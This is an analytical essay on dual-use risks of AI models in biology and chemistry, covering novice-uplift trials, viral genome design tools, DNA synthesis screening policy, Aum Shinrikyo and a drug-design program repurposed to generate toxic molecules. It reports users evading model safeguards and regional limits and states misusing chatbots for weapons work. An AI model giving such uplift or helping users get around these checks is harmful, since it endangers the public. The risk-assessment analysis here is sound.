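# Dual-use risks of private AI models in biology, chemistry and physics, and how executives and governments can respond

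## What dual-use scientific AI is and who has to decide about it

Dual-use scientific AI is artificial intelligence that helps people do legitimate research in biology, chemistry or physics and could also help them cause serious harm. The term "dual-use" is older than the technology. Export officials apply it to goods with both civilian and military uses, and biologists apply it to findings that could help a doctor or an attacker. For example, several nations pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now inject tiny amounts of it against migraine. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine.

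Private companies own the most capable of these systems, so their executives now make decisions that once fell mostly to governments, universities and journal editors. They often do so before anyone outside the company knows there is a decision to make.

### The systems and the vocabulary

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. One example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can write code, draft a letter and answer questions about virology. A biological design tool is a specialised model trained on biological data, such as sequences or structures, to predict or design molecules or genomes. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024) distinguished the two by the data they process, which is ordinary language for language models and biological data for design tools. Two examples of design tools from the Belfer Center's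 *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* are AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules fit together, and Evo 2, which models sequences on the scale of whole genomes. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, and almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

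The two kinds of system are increasingly used together. A frontier model can now operate a design tool for a user who only types requests in plain English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may have capabilities that testers miss when they examine either part alone. A reassuring test of the chatbot by itself may therefore not show an executive that the combined system is safe.

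An open-weight model, such as Evo 2, is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and alter. A company that hosts its own model can add a filter or close a user's account at any time. Once a model's parameters have been released and copied, nobody can recall them, and users can remove any built-in safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says most biological AI tools are open-weight, and cites a survey of 375 of them that found safeguards of any kind in only 3%.

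Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before any release. If a developer's scientists spend three months running a new model on protein-design problems before its release, a policy that begins at release does not cover that work.

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with a model than with their other resources, such as internet search. Before the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with a language model as well, an uplift of 15 percentage points. The tasks proved much harder for novices than the experts consulted had suggested, and the paper stresses the gap between a model's benchmark scores and its practical use to a beginner. Companies also use the word more loosely. Anthropic's *Detecting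 and countering misuse of AI* (2026) applies it to the speed, scale and depth that AI adds to an operation, for which there may be no comparison group. Readers who see "limited uplift" in a safety document should check which meaning is intended.

### Three ways a model can matter to national security

A capable model might let an unskilled person do what only an expert could do before, let an expert do something nobody could do before, or help a state speed up an existing weapons programme. Public argument tends to merge these cases under a phrase like "AI biorisk". David Manheim, a researcher in the field, objected in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing."

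People who want to commit mass murder rarely have the training to do it with biological weapons, which has so far helped protect people. The Center for a New American Security (2024) notes that terrorists and lone attackers have repeatedly tried biological attacks, with limited success because the work is so intricate. The worry is that a model could give novices some of the skill they lack by gathering scattered knowledge and helping with failed experiments. To find out whether it does, testers have to compare beginners with and without the model, using harmless stand-in tasks because the real ones might breach the law or weapons treaties. These studies are hard to do well, and Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that some earlier ones had only 8 to 10 participants. Because the dangerous novice is one anonymous customer among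 millions, the response has to cover all customers. It consists mainly of refusals and classifiers (separate programs that label requests or answers as dangerous) on the public product, and of checks by firms that sell synthetic DNA.

A trial of beginners shows almost nothing about what a trained virologist could do with the same model. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier, and make deadlier outcomes possible, without lowering any skill barrier. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have already produced working viruses from 16 AI-designed genomes, according to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the work has medical promise. To test for this kind of danger, a company needs to have specialists use the model together with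 its tools, and to compare their results with the best existing work in their field. Eventually someone also has to check designs in a laboratory, because many AI-generated designs fail there. Blocking the subject for everyone is a poor response because drug developers would lose most. Anthropic concluded from its own cases that a classifier cannot reliably determine a highly technical user's intent, and that the safe course is to offer such capabilities only to vetted users, an arrangement known as trusted access.

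A state weapons programme already has scientists, laboratories and money, so what it gains from an AI model is time and staff. Anthropic reports that an actor it linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer used its Claude model to draft a specification for an anti-torpedo system and a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, and to critique the drafts as a hostile reviewer would. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on rocket guidance; its one known test flight appears to have failed. Much of this work is ordinary engineering and paperwork, so no test of a model's dangerous knowledge would detect it. The useful evidence is a record of what customers do with the model, read by someone who knows where the programme is stuck. State programmes therefore call for different responses, including account investigations, limits by country, export controls and intelligence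 sharing. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, argued in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons and that their researchers should be denied these models. That policy would also shut out many people who have nothing to do with weapons. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

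There is no agreement on which of the three deserves the most attention. The Belfer Center ranks lowered barriers first in the near term and AI-assisted pathogen design first in long-term severity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about both malicious amateurs and experts who could do more damage than before. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that there is no scientific consensus yet on the level of risk. It seems clear, though, that evidence about one risk does not carry over to the others. For example, a company that has shown its model is useless to beginners has not shown that it is safe to sell to a weapons institute.

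### How science differs from cyber security

The practice of withholding a model's most dangerous capabilities took hold in 2026, beginning with hacking. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. It gave a small group of organisations access for defensive testing. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, this was the first time a major developer had judged a system too dangerous for release since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and some security experts did not accept the most alarming claims about Mythos. On 16 April OpenAI took a similar approach in biology, limiting GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to vetted customers.

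Giving defenders a model first makes sense in cyber security because they can find and fix flaws, leaving fewer for attackers to exploit once they have an equally good model. A software firm can often write a patch within days of learning about a flaw, although its customers may take months to install it.

Biology has no quick fix comparable to a software patch. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record. Detection is also slow, and the Belfer Center observes that public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. Treaties take even longer. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and still has no inspectorate. Open models, meanwhile, have historically trailed proprietary ones by three to seven months, according to the research institute Epoch AI, cited in an April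 2026 TIME article that Vesti.bg published in Bulgarian. If that lag holds for biology, and it may not, restricting a proprietary model would delay access to similar capabilities for less time than the fastest vaccine took. The restriction would then help only to the extent that defences already exist or are built during the delay.

However, an attack on software requires only a computer, whereas an attack with a pathogen still requires equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. These obstacles slow an attacker down and give others a chance to notice, for example when the attacker orders DNA from a supplier. The Belfer Center thinks the obstacles are weakening, though they still exist.

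Biological capabilities are also harder to test than cyber capabilities. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a group that tests models for AI companies, told The Irish Times that a jump in cyber capability is easy to detect, while detecting a biological one would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND said nobody can test the whole path to a bioweapon, because that would mean letting a test subject build one. Biological attacks are also much rarer than cyberattacks, which happen daily, so there is no comparable body of data on them, as Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TIME. Executives in this field will therefore have weaker evidence than their colleagues in cyber security, and the harms they are deciding about are harder to undo.

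### What the company knows and what the state knows

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes of the last century and owned the laboratories and the secrets. With frontier AI, the company that trains a model sees its capabilities first, holds the test results and customer records, and usually chooses the release date. Outsiders get access late, and only if the company invites them. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records first access on 26 October, a final report on 13 November and public release on 17 November, 22 days after first access and four days after the final report. The testers were able to examine versions without safeguards, which were unavailable to the public, because OpenAI supplied them.

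The company also sees how people use the model once it is on sale. Anthropic claims that providers are gaining a view of threats that even governments lack, and says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible bioweapons-related misuse of its own platform. Officials hold information the company needs to interpret such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of the relevant data is classified, particularly on the use of AI by states. A company's chemist may be able to establish that an answer is correct, but perhaps only a few dozen people with security clearances could judge whether it would solve a problem that has held up a foreign programme for years, and they may not be free to explain their judgement.

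Inside the company the knowledge is split again:

- The safety lead knows the test results and how hard the testers tried. They do not normally know the classified baseline, and so can misjudge in both directions.
- The security lead knows about suspicious accounts and attempted thefts of the model. Identity and motive are harder. Anthropic could not verify one Russia-based drone team's claim to have money from the defence ministry, which an intelligence service might well be able to check.
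- The chief executive can see all of this together with the revenue forecast and what competitors are doing, but mostly in summary, and has a direct interest in the answer.
- The board can overrule the chief executive. It depends on management for nearly everything it knows, unless it arranges to hear from the safety lead or the outside testers directly.
- Officials have the intelligence and the legal powers. They cannot ask about a capability if nobody has told them that it exists.

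Law can only partly close the last of these gaps. The EU requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess biological risk. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report that risk, and that outsiders can see little of how companies escalate worrying findings internally.

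### Two opposed worries

One worry is that companies alone will decide how much danger the public has to bear. US congressman Greg Casar said, "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," Common Dreams reported. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told TIME that nobody lets companies decide how much toxic pollution may go into a child's drinking water; that decision belongs to government, though one can argue about how well government makes it. Even a careful, well-intentioned company is under pressure to move faster when a rival is careless, and a voluntary promise lasts only as long as the people who made it want to keep it. Anthropic's own policy framework of June 2026 proposed that developers be required to test for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators and answer to the government (Anthropic, 2026).

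The opposite worry is that governments will use the danger to gain control of civilian science. Most of what these models do in biology is ordinary research, so a rule broad enough to cover a hidden weapons project will also cover many vaccine projects. The Belfer Center counts overreaching regulation as itself a national security risk because it could slow American medicine and AI. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) describes a similar debate among scientists who build protein-design tools, between open research and biosecurity protections. Officials might also use such a power for other purposes. In February 2026, amid a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company and called it "woke". By April the White House was describing a meeting with Anthropic's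 CEO, Dario Amodei, as productive. The same officials would hold any licensing power over scientific models, and their decisions could shift just as quickly.

Companies already exercise some of the control that people fear from governments. Batalis pointed out that it is harder to define a "legitimate" researcher outside US institutions, so vetting may exclude foreign scientists who have done nothing wrong. In the biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, it banned working scientists who had evaded its regional limits, but said it was not claiming that they intended harm. A government might have made the same decision based on better intelligence, but in many countries the scientists could then have asked a court to review it. They have much less recourse under a company's terms of service.

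## Judging the danger in biology

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to the country on 13 October 2026. He said that among possible misuses of AI, he attached most weight to its potential to change the stakes on biological weapons, though he described the danger as "not yet realised". According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he worried that models might give dangerous knowledge to unsophisticated groups that have wanted it for decades, and that they might generate pathogens nobody has seen before. MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which McCallum said would separate "the bluster from the realities", as CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reported. AI companies also have to separate real dangers from exaggerated ones, and they have to do it mostly with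 public evidence, which is uneven.

A person who wants to cause harm with a pathogen has to complete roughly six stages: learn what to make and how, settle on a design, acquire materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent, and release it. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so a model adds danger only where it removes an obstacle that would have stopped someone. For example, a perfect answer about design would be of little help to a group that cannot keep cells alive.

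The evidence that models help is strongest for knowledge. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the research organisation METR (2026). The evidence on design is mixed. Specialised tools can now write working genomes for very simple viruses, but general-purpose models are less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that general-purpose models answered questions well but were weak at the end-to-end design of plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells.

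Very little evidence exists on how much a model would help with acquisition, because experimenters usually give participants their supplies. One large public trial has tested laboratory work, and its result was modest and uncertain. Nobody can responsibly run an experiment on production or release, so opinions about how much a model would help with those stages are mostly inference.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

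That one large trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, is the study in which forecasters had expected language models to add 15 percentage points to novices' success. Researchers at Active Site, a group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

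The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and were the best available in mid-2025. They ran without safety classifiers, so an overcautious filter cannot explain the result. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The two groups differ by a single person. A standard approximation gives the range of true differences that would fit these numbers:

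- Difference: 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points
- Standard error: √(5.2 × 94.8 / 77 + 6.6 × 93.4 / 76) ≈ 3.8 points
- 95% interval: −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6 points

The models might have changed novices' success rate by anywhere from a drop of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The approximation behind this range is rough because there were only nine successes, but another common method moves each end by just a point or so.

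This range excludes the large effects that people expected. The researchers planned their trial assuming that models would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, and even the forecasters' smaller gain lies well outside the interval. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rise from 6.6% to 12%, for example, is nearly a doubling and fits the data. The team calculated that a trial with so few successes had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. An executive who reads in a safety document that this trial found "no uplift" can take this to mean "no large uplift from models of mid-2025".

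After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that a novice with a language model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that models helped at all at about 85%. Because they chose this analysis after the fact, it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance, but it is consistent with their other results. People with models did better at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who reaches a late one has already passed the earlier ones. Active Site's *Does frontier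 AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a positive trend that is not statistically significant, which seems a fair summary.

Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on its advisory board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up. The researchers say the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

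### Why the novices gained so little

Much laboratory skill is tacit, so people learn it by doing and watching and struggle to put it into words. A beginner can read that cells should look healthy and still not recognise unhealthy ones. The trial offers some support for this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less confident in them, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped. If tacit skill were the only obstacle, better chatbots would do little for a novice.

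SecureBio and RAND have since read the participants' conversations with the models and found another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave wrong advice. Its summary graphic shows a mid-2025 model recommending the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. The original team had also noticed that participants with models asked for their materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones.

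This strongly affects how long the trial's result will remain reassuring. Hands-on skill will probably remain an obstacle for some time, but developers are working hard to remove their models' mistakes, mostly to help legitimate scientists. A company that cites the 2025 result to defend a 2026 model may be relying on errors that its new model no longer makes. Better advice may not lead novices to complete more experiments, since they still have to ask the right questions and carry out the answers. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this size with 2026 models, so the effect of the improvement is still unknown.

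On computer tasks, the gains were already large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could. Of the participants, 89.6% said they had little difficulty getting information of dual-use relevance despite the models' safeguards.

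The two studies measured different things, and a model might help a novice so much more on a test than in the laboratory for several reasons. A test supplies the question, usually in an expert's precise vocabulary, while a novice in the laboratory has to work out what to ask and often cannot tell that an answer is wrong until the experiment has failed. Some of the necessary information is also visual, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work.

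Errors also build up in an experiment, because a wrong choice early on can spoil everything after it, whereas a wrong answer in a test loses only one mark. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a novice gets each one right 80% of the time. They will complete the whole procedure about one time in nine. If better advice raises the figure for each step to 90%, they will complete it about one time in three. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because real steps are not independent and participants in the trial could try again as often as they liked. The same mechanism may help explain UK AISI's plasmid result, since a complete design needs many correct decisions in a row and an answer to a question may need only one.

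It also means that a model's practical usefulness could change faster than its test scores. As long as most novices fail at some step in the chain, steady improvement in the model barely changes the number who finish. Later, the same improvement could raise that number quickly. A company should therefore record how far people get as well as whether they finish, as the Active Site team did.

### Specialised design tools

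RAND observes that much of the attention in this field has gone to large language models. Biological design tools need separate treatment because they provide no instruction, and their designs are useful mainly to people who already know how to make and test them.

In the best-known demonstration, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used models from the Evo family to write complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a small phage that biologists have studied for decades. They built and tested around 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Some of these differed substantially from any known phage.

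A success rate of one in twenty is high enough to be useful to a laboratory that can build hundreds of designs. Before this work it was reasonable to doubt that a model could write a whole viral genome that functioned. The result is much weaker evidence about viruses that infect people. Many of those have longer genomes, and all of them have to cope with an immune system. A researcher can learn within a day or so whether a phage kills bacteria in a dish, but there is no quick or safe way to learn whether a new virus would spread among humans, so a designer would be guessing. Evo 2's developers had also left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, though the next developer may not do the same.

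Rules based on computing power tend to miss biological design tools. Lawmakers often use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training as a sign of how capable it is. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. This works reasonably well for general-purpose models, since more computing has usually brought broader ability. A design tool learns from one kind of data to do one kind of job, so it can do that job very well with far less computing. Evo 2, one of the largest, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, around a fifth of the EU threshold, and many useful tools took a small fraction of that. Even above the threshold, such tools would probably fall outside the EU's presumption because they are not general-purpose.

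Regulators could set a lower threshold for biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That threshold would have covered Evo 2 but missed many smaller tools, including some that might matter more. A tool's training data and the things it can design are better guides to its danger than its size, but they are harder to write into a rule because an expert has to judge each case.

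### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A digital genome is only information until someone makes it, and most laboratories order their synthetic DNA from specialist companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between digital know-how and biological capability. Screening their orders is therefore the main physical check on what AI models might help people design, and it works whichever model the customer used, if any.

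A responsible supplier first compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a worrying match, the supplier looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes this process from the point of view of a company that does it. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, so a competitor that skips it may win the business.

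American companies started to take precautions after scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Screening has been voluntary for most of the time since then. The US government first gained real leverage through research funding. In April 2024 the White House released a framework that would require scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that followed it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework.

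The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes effect in phases and applies in full from October 2027.

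The policy goes further than its predecessor on benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. New machines must block any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will also test suppliers and their software with simulated dangerous orders, whereas the old system relied on companies to vouch for themselves. A researcher who violates the policy can immediately lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

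The largest gap is that the policy covers only buyers with federal money. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. Many suppliers serve both kinds of customer and may find it simpler to screen everyone, but they are not required to. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an account of Science magazine's reporting, Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for what it has to do in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought that the policy would make misuse harder, but that some key terms were still vague enough to exploit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers are encouraged but not required to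 take back. She added that DNA can be altered without ordering it.

AI creates a technical problem too, because a database of known threats works well when a dangerous sequence resembles something in it, but less well when a design tool has produced something unfamiliar. Screeners would like to identify sequences by what they do instead of what they look like. US officials had already set 13 October 2026 as the date for a standard based on function, but *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that by early October they had not issued the guidance they had promised to go with it. Under the November policy, NIST maintains both the list of worrying sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. AI may eventually help with screening as well. A start-up called Radical Numerics claims that its own model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according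 to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

Foreign suppliers are harder to regulate. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, and a customer refused in one country can try another. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful than most, arguing in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if foreign firms have to screen in order to sell in the United States, many may start screening everywhere without waiting for a treaty. That depends on how much they want American customers, and a policy that covers only federally funded buyers gives them less reason to comply than a market-wide rule would.

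Congress could write such a rule. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies' support is welcome, but the burden of screening falls on another industry, and their support should not count as a substitute for safeguards on their own models.

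Even a successful screening system will have gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The funder wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Meeting those targets would be an achievement, but could still leave up to a fifth of providers not screening both. The goals therefore also include keeping attackers uncertain about which providers might let an order through. This is hard to reconcile with public accountability, because a regulator that published every provider's test results would show attackers which ones are weak.

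### How much weight the danger deserves

Sceptics of the danger have a good case. Laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, and in the best trial so far, language models did not measurably help novices to complete it. That trial also left out some of the hardest parts, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, and set separate tasks that nobody had to combine into a whole project. A real attacker would have to arrange everything in secret, then produce and release the agent. Millions of people have used capable chatbots for years, yet there is no publicly known biological attack that an AI model made possible.

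The absence of an attack so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an AI-assisted attack had been 10% in each of the four years since chatbots became widely available, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. Four years without an attack can rule out frequent attacks, but they are consistent with both a negligible risk and one high enough to alarm governments. The most capable models have also been available for only part of that time.

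The sceptic will find it harder to dismiss the risk from skilled people, who already have the laboratory, the materials and the tacit knowledge. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London regards them as the most serious concern today, in a Guardian analysis that enikos.gr's *MI5* relayed. She thinks AI amplifies people's existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. The five suspicious biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 all involved scientists, so testing only with beginners would leave out the users whom Anthropic was worried enough to investigate. The cases do not show that scientists are the main danger, because Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm and novices may be easier to refuse at the outset.

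The remaining argument is about scale. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people has the same expected toll as a thousand certain deaths a year, which most governments would act to prevent. But nobody knows whether one in a thousand is the right figure, and the same arithmetic could justify almost any restriction if the imagined catastrophe were large enough. A more useful figure for a company is how much its own model changes the probability, given what people can already do with other models and the internet. There is hardly any public evidence for estimating that change when a trained biologist uses a 2026 model.

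Some precautions are worth taking whoever turns out to be right. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccine research and preparing hospitals. A country would need vaccine research and prepared hospitals in a natural pandemic as much as in a deliberate one.

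## Judging the danger in chemistry and explosives

A chemical weapon can contaminate rescuers and hospital staff, but it does not reproduce, so the number of people it hurts depends on how much of it an attacker makes and how much of that reaches people. To do ten times the harm, an attacker needs roughly ten times as much of the chemical or a much better means of delivery. By contrast, if an infection starts with one person and each patient passes it to two others, the tenth round of transmission produces 1,024 new cases.

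In biology, much of the danger lies in knowledge and design, because a small amount of a contagious agent might be enough for an attack. In chemistry, most of the difficulty comes after the design stage. The attacker has to obtain precursors (the ingredients, many of them regulated), produce the agent in quantity without poisoning the workers or alerting the neighbours, and then disperse it. States have done all of this. Iraq's air force killed several thousand people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, and no group outside a government has killed close to that many in a chemical attack. OpenAI puts biology and chemistry under one capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards, but the obstacles differ enough that a company should examine the two fields separately.

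### What Aum Shinrikyo could and could not do

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end. By the early 1990s it had a great deal of money and thousands of members, including graduate chemists, doctors and engineers. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains. Fourteen people died, one of them 25 years later, and more than 5,000 went to hospital, many of them frightened but not poisoned.

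Aum's chemists made sarin, a nerve agent, decades before AI chatbots existed, but they failed to make it in bulk. The group built a plant that was supposed to produce about 70 tonnes, but it leaked, made workers ill and never ran as planned. On New Year's Day 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near one of the group's compounds, after which the leaders destroyed most of their stock. By March the police were closing in and the leaders expected a raid, so members made the batch for the subway attack in a hurry. It was impure as a result, and they released it by crude means.

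Advice from a model might have changed some of this. Aum already knew which agent it wanted and how to make a little of it, so a model that supplied only that knowledge would have added nothing. But the problems at the plant were ordinary chemical engineering problems, and a model that could diagnose faults from a description might have helped. It might also have criticised the plan for the attack. It could not have supplied the precursors, removed the smell that neighbours complained about or stopped the police investigation. It is also unclear whether anyone would have listened, since Asahara made the important decisions and his followers could not overrule him.

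Aum is an imperfect guide to what a group could do today. Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation, which gave Aum years that a similar group would probably not get now, and few extremist groups have had its money or scientists. But the case still matters because a model could in principle do some of the scientists' work. Aum also spent years trying to make biological weapons and, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody with them, which suggests that chemistry was the easier route to a working weapon.

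A company that tests whether its model helps beginners learn chemistry would miss the help that Aum needed most. To measure that help, the company would have to give the model to process engineers working on a harmless production problem and compare their progress with that of engineers without the model.

### The 2022 toxic-molecule experiment

In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to talk about how its kind of AI could be misused. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company published the result in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi. Ekins presents the paper and describes the events around it in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The company had worked on Ebola and on neurotoxins, yet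 the idea of misuse "had never previously struck us". The invitation seems to have prompted the company to consider it. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, an account from the same conference series, speakers often start thinking about misuse once the organisers have invited them.

The company owned a program that proposed new molecules and scored them, rewarding predicted medical effects and penalizing predicted toxicity. The team changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity too. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, the program produced 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the team had set. They included VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents ever made, and several other known chemical weapons, although none of these were in the training data. Many of the other molecules were new, and the program predicted that they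 would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program and how productive the search then is, but not how toxic the particular structures are. That seems right. The appearance of VX is some evidence that the search was heading towards real poisons. But a program that predicts toxicity is usually least reliable for molecules unlike those it learned from, and the most alarming candidates were the unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows what share of the 40,000 would have been as toxic as predicted.

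Even after a correct prediction, most of the work remains. Someone has to find a way to make the molecule, obtain the ingredients, survive the process and end up with something stable enough to store. Margaret Kosal of the Georgia Institute of Technology said in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that this is difficult for known chemicals and harder for new ones, whose properties nobody has studied. A safety assessment that measures danger by counting lethal doses ignores these difficulties and will greatly exaggerate the danger. The 2022 paper puts a fatal dose of VX at 6 to 10 milligrams, so a kilogram contains at least 100,000 fatal doses, but no attacker could divide it evenly among 100,000 people.

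Aum already had enough toxic molecules to choose from, and a list of 40,000 more would not have fixed the problems at its plant. New molecules would mainly interest someone who already had a good laboratory and a reason to prefer an unfamiliar poison, such as making detection or attribution harder, and that is more likely to be a state than a terrorist group.

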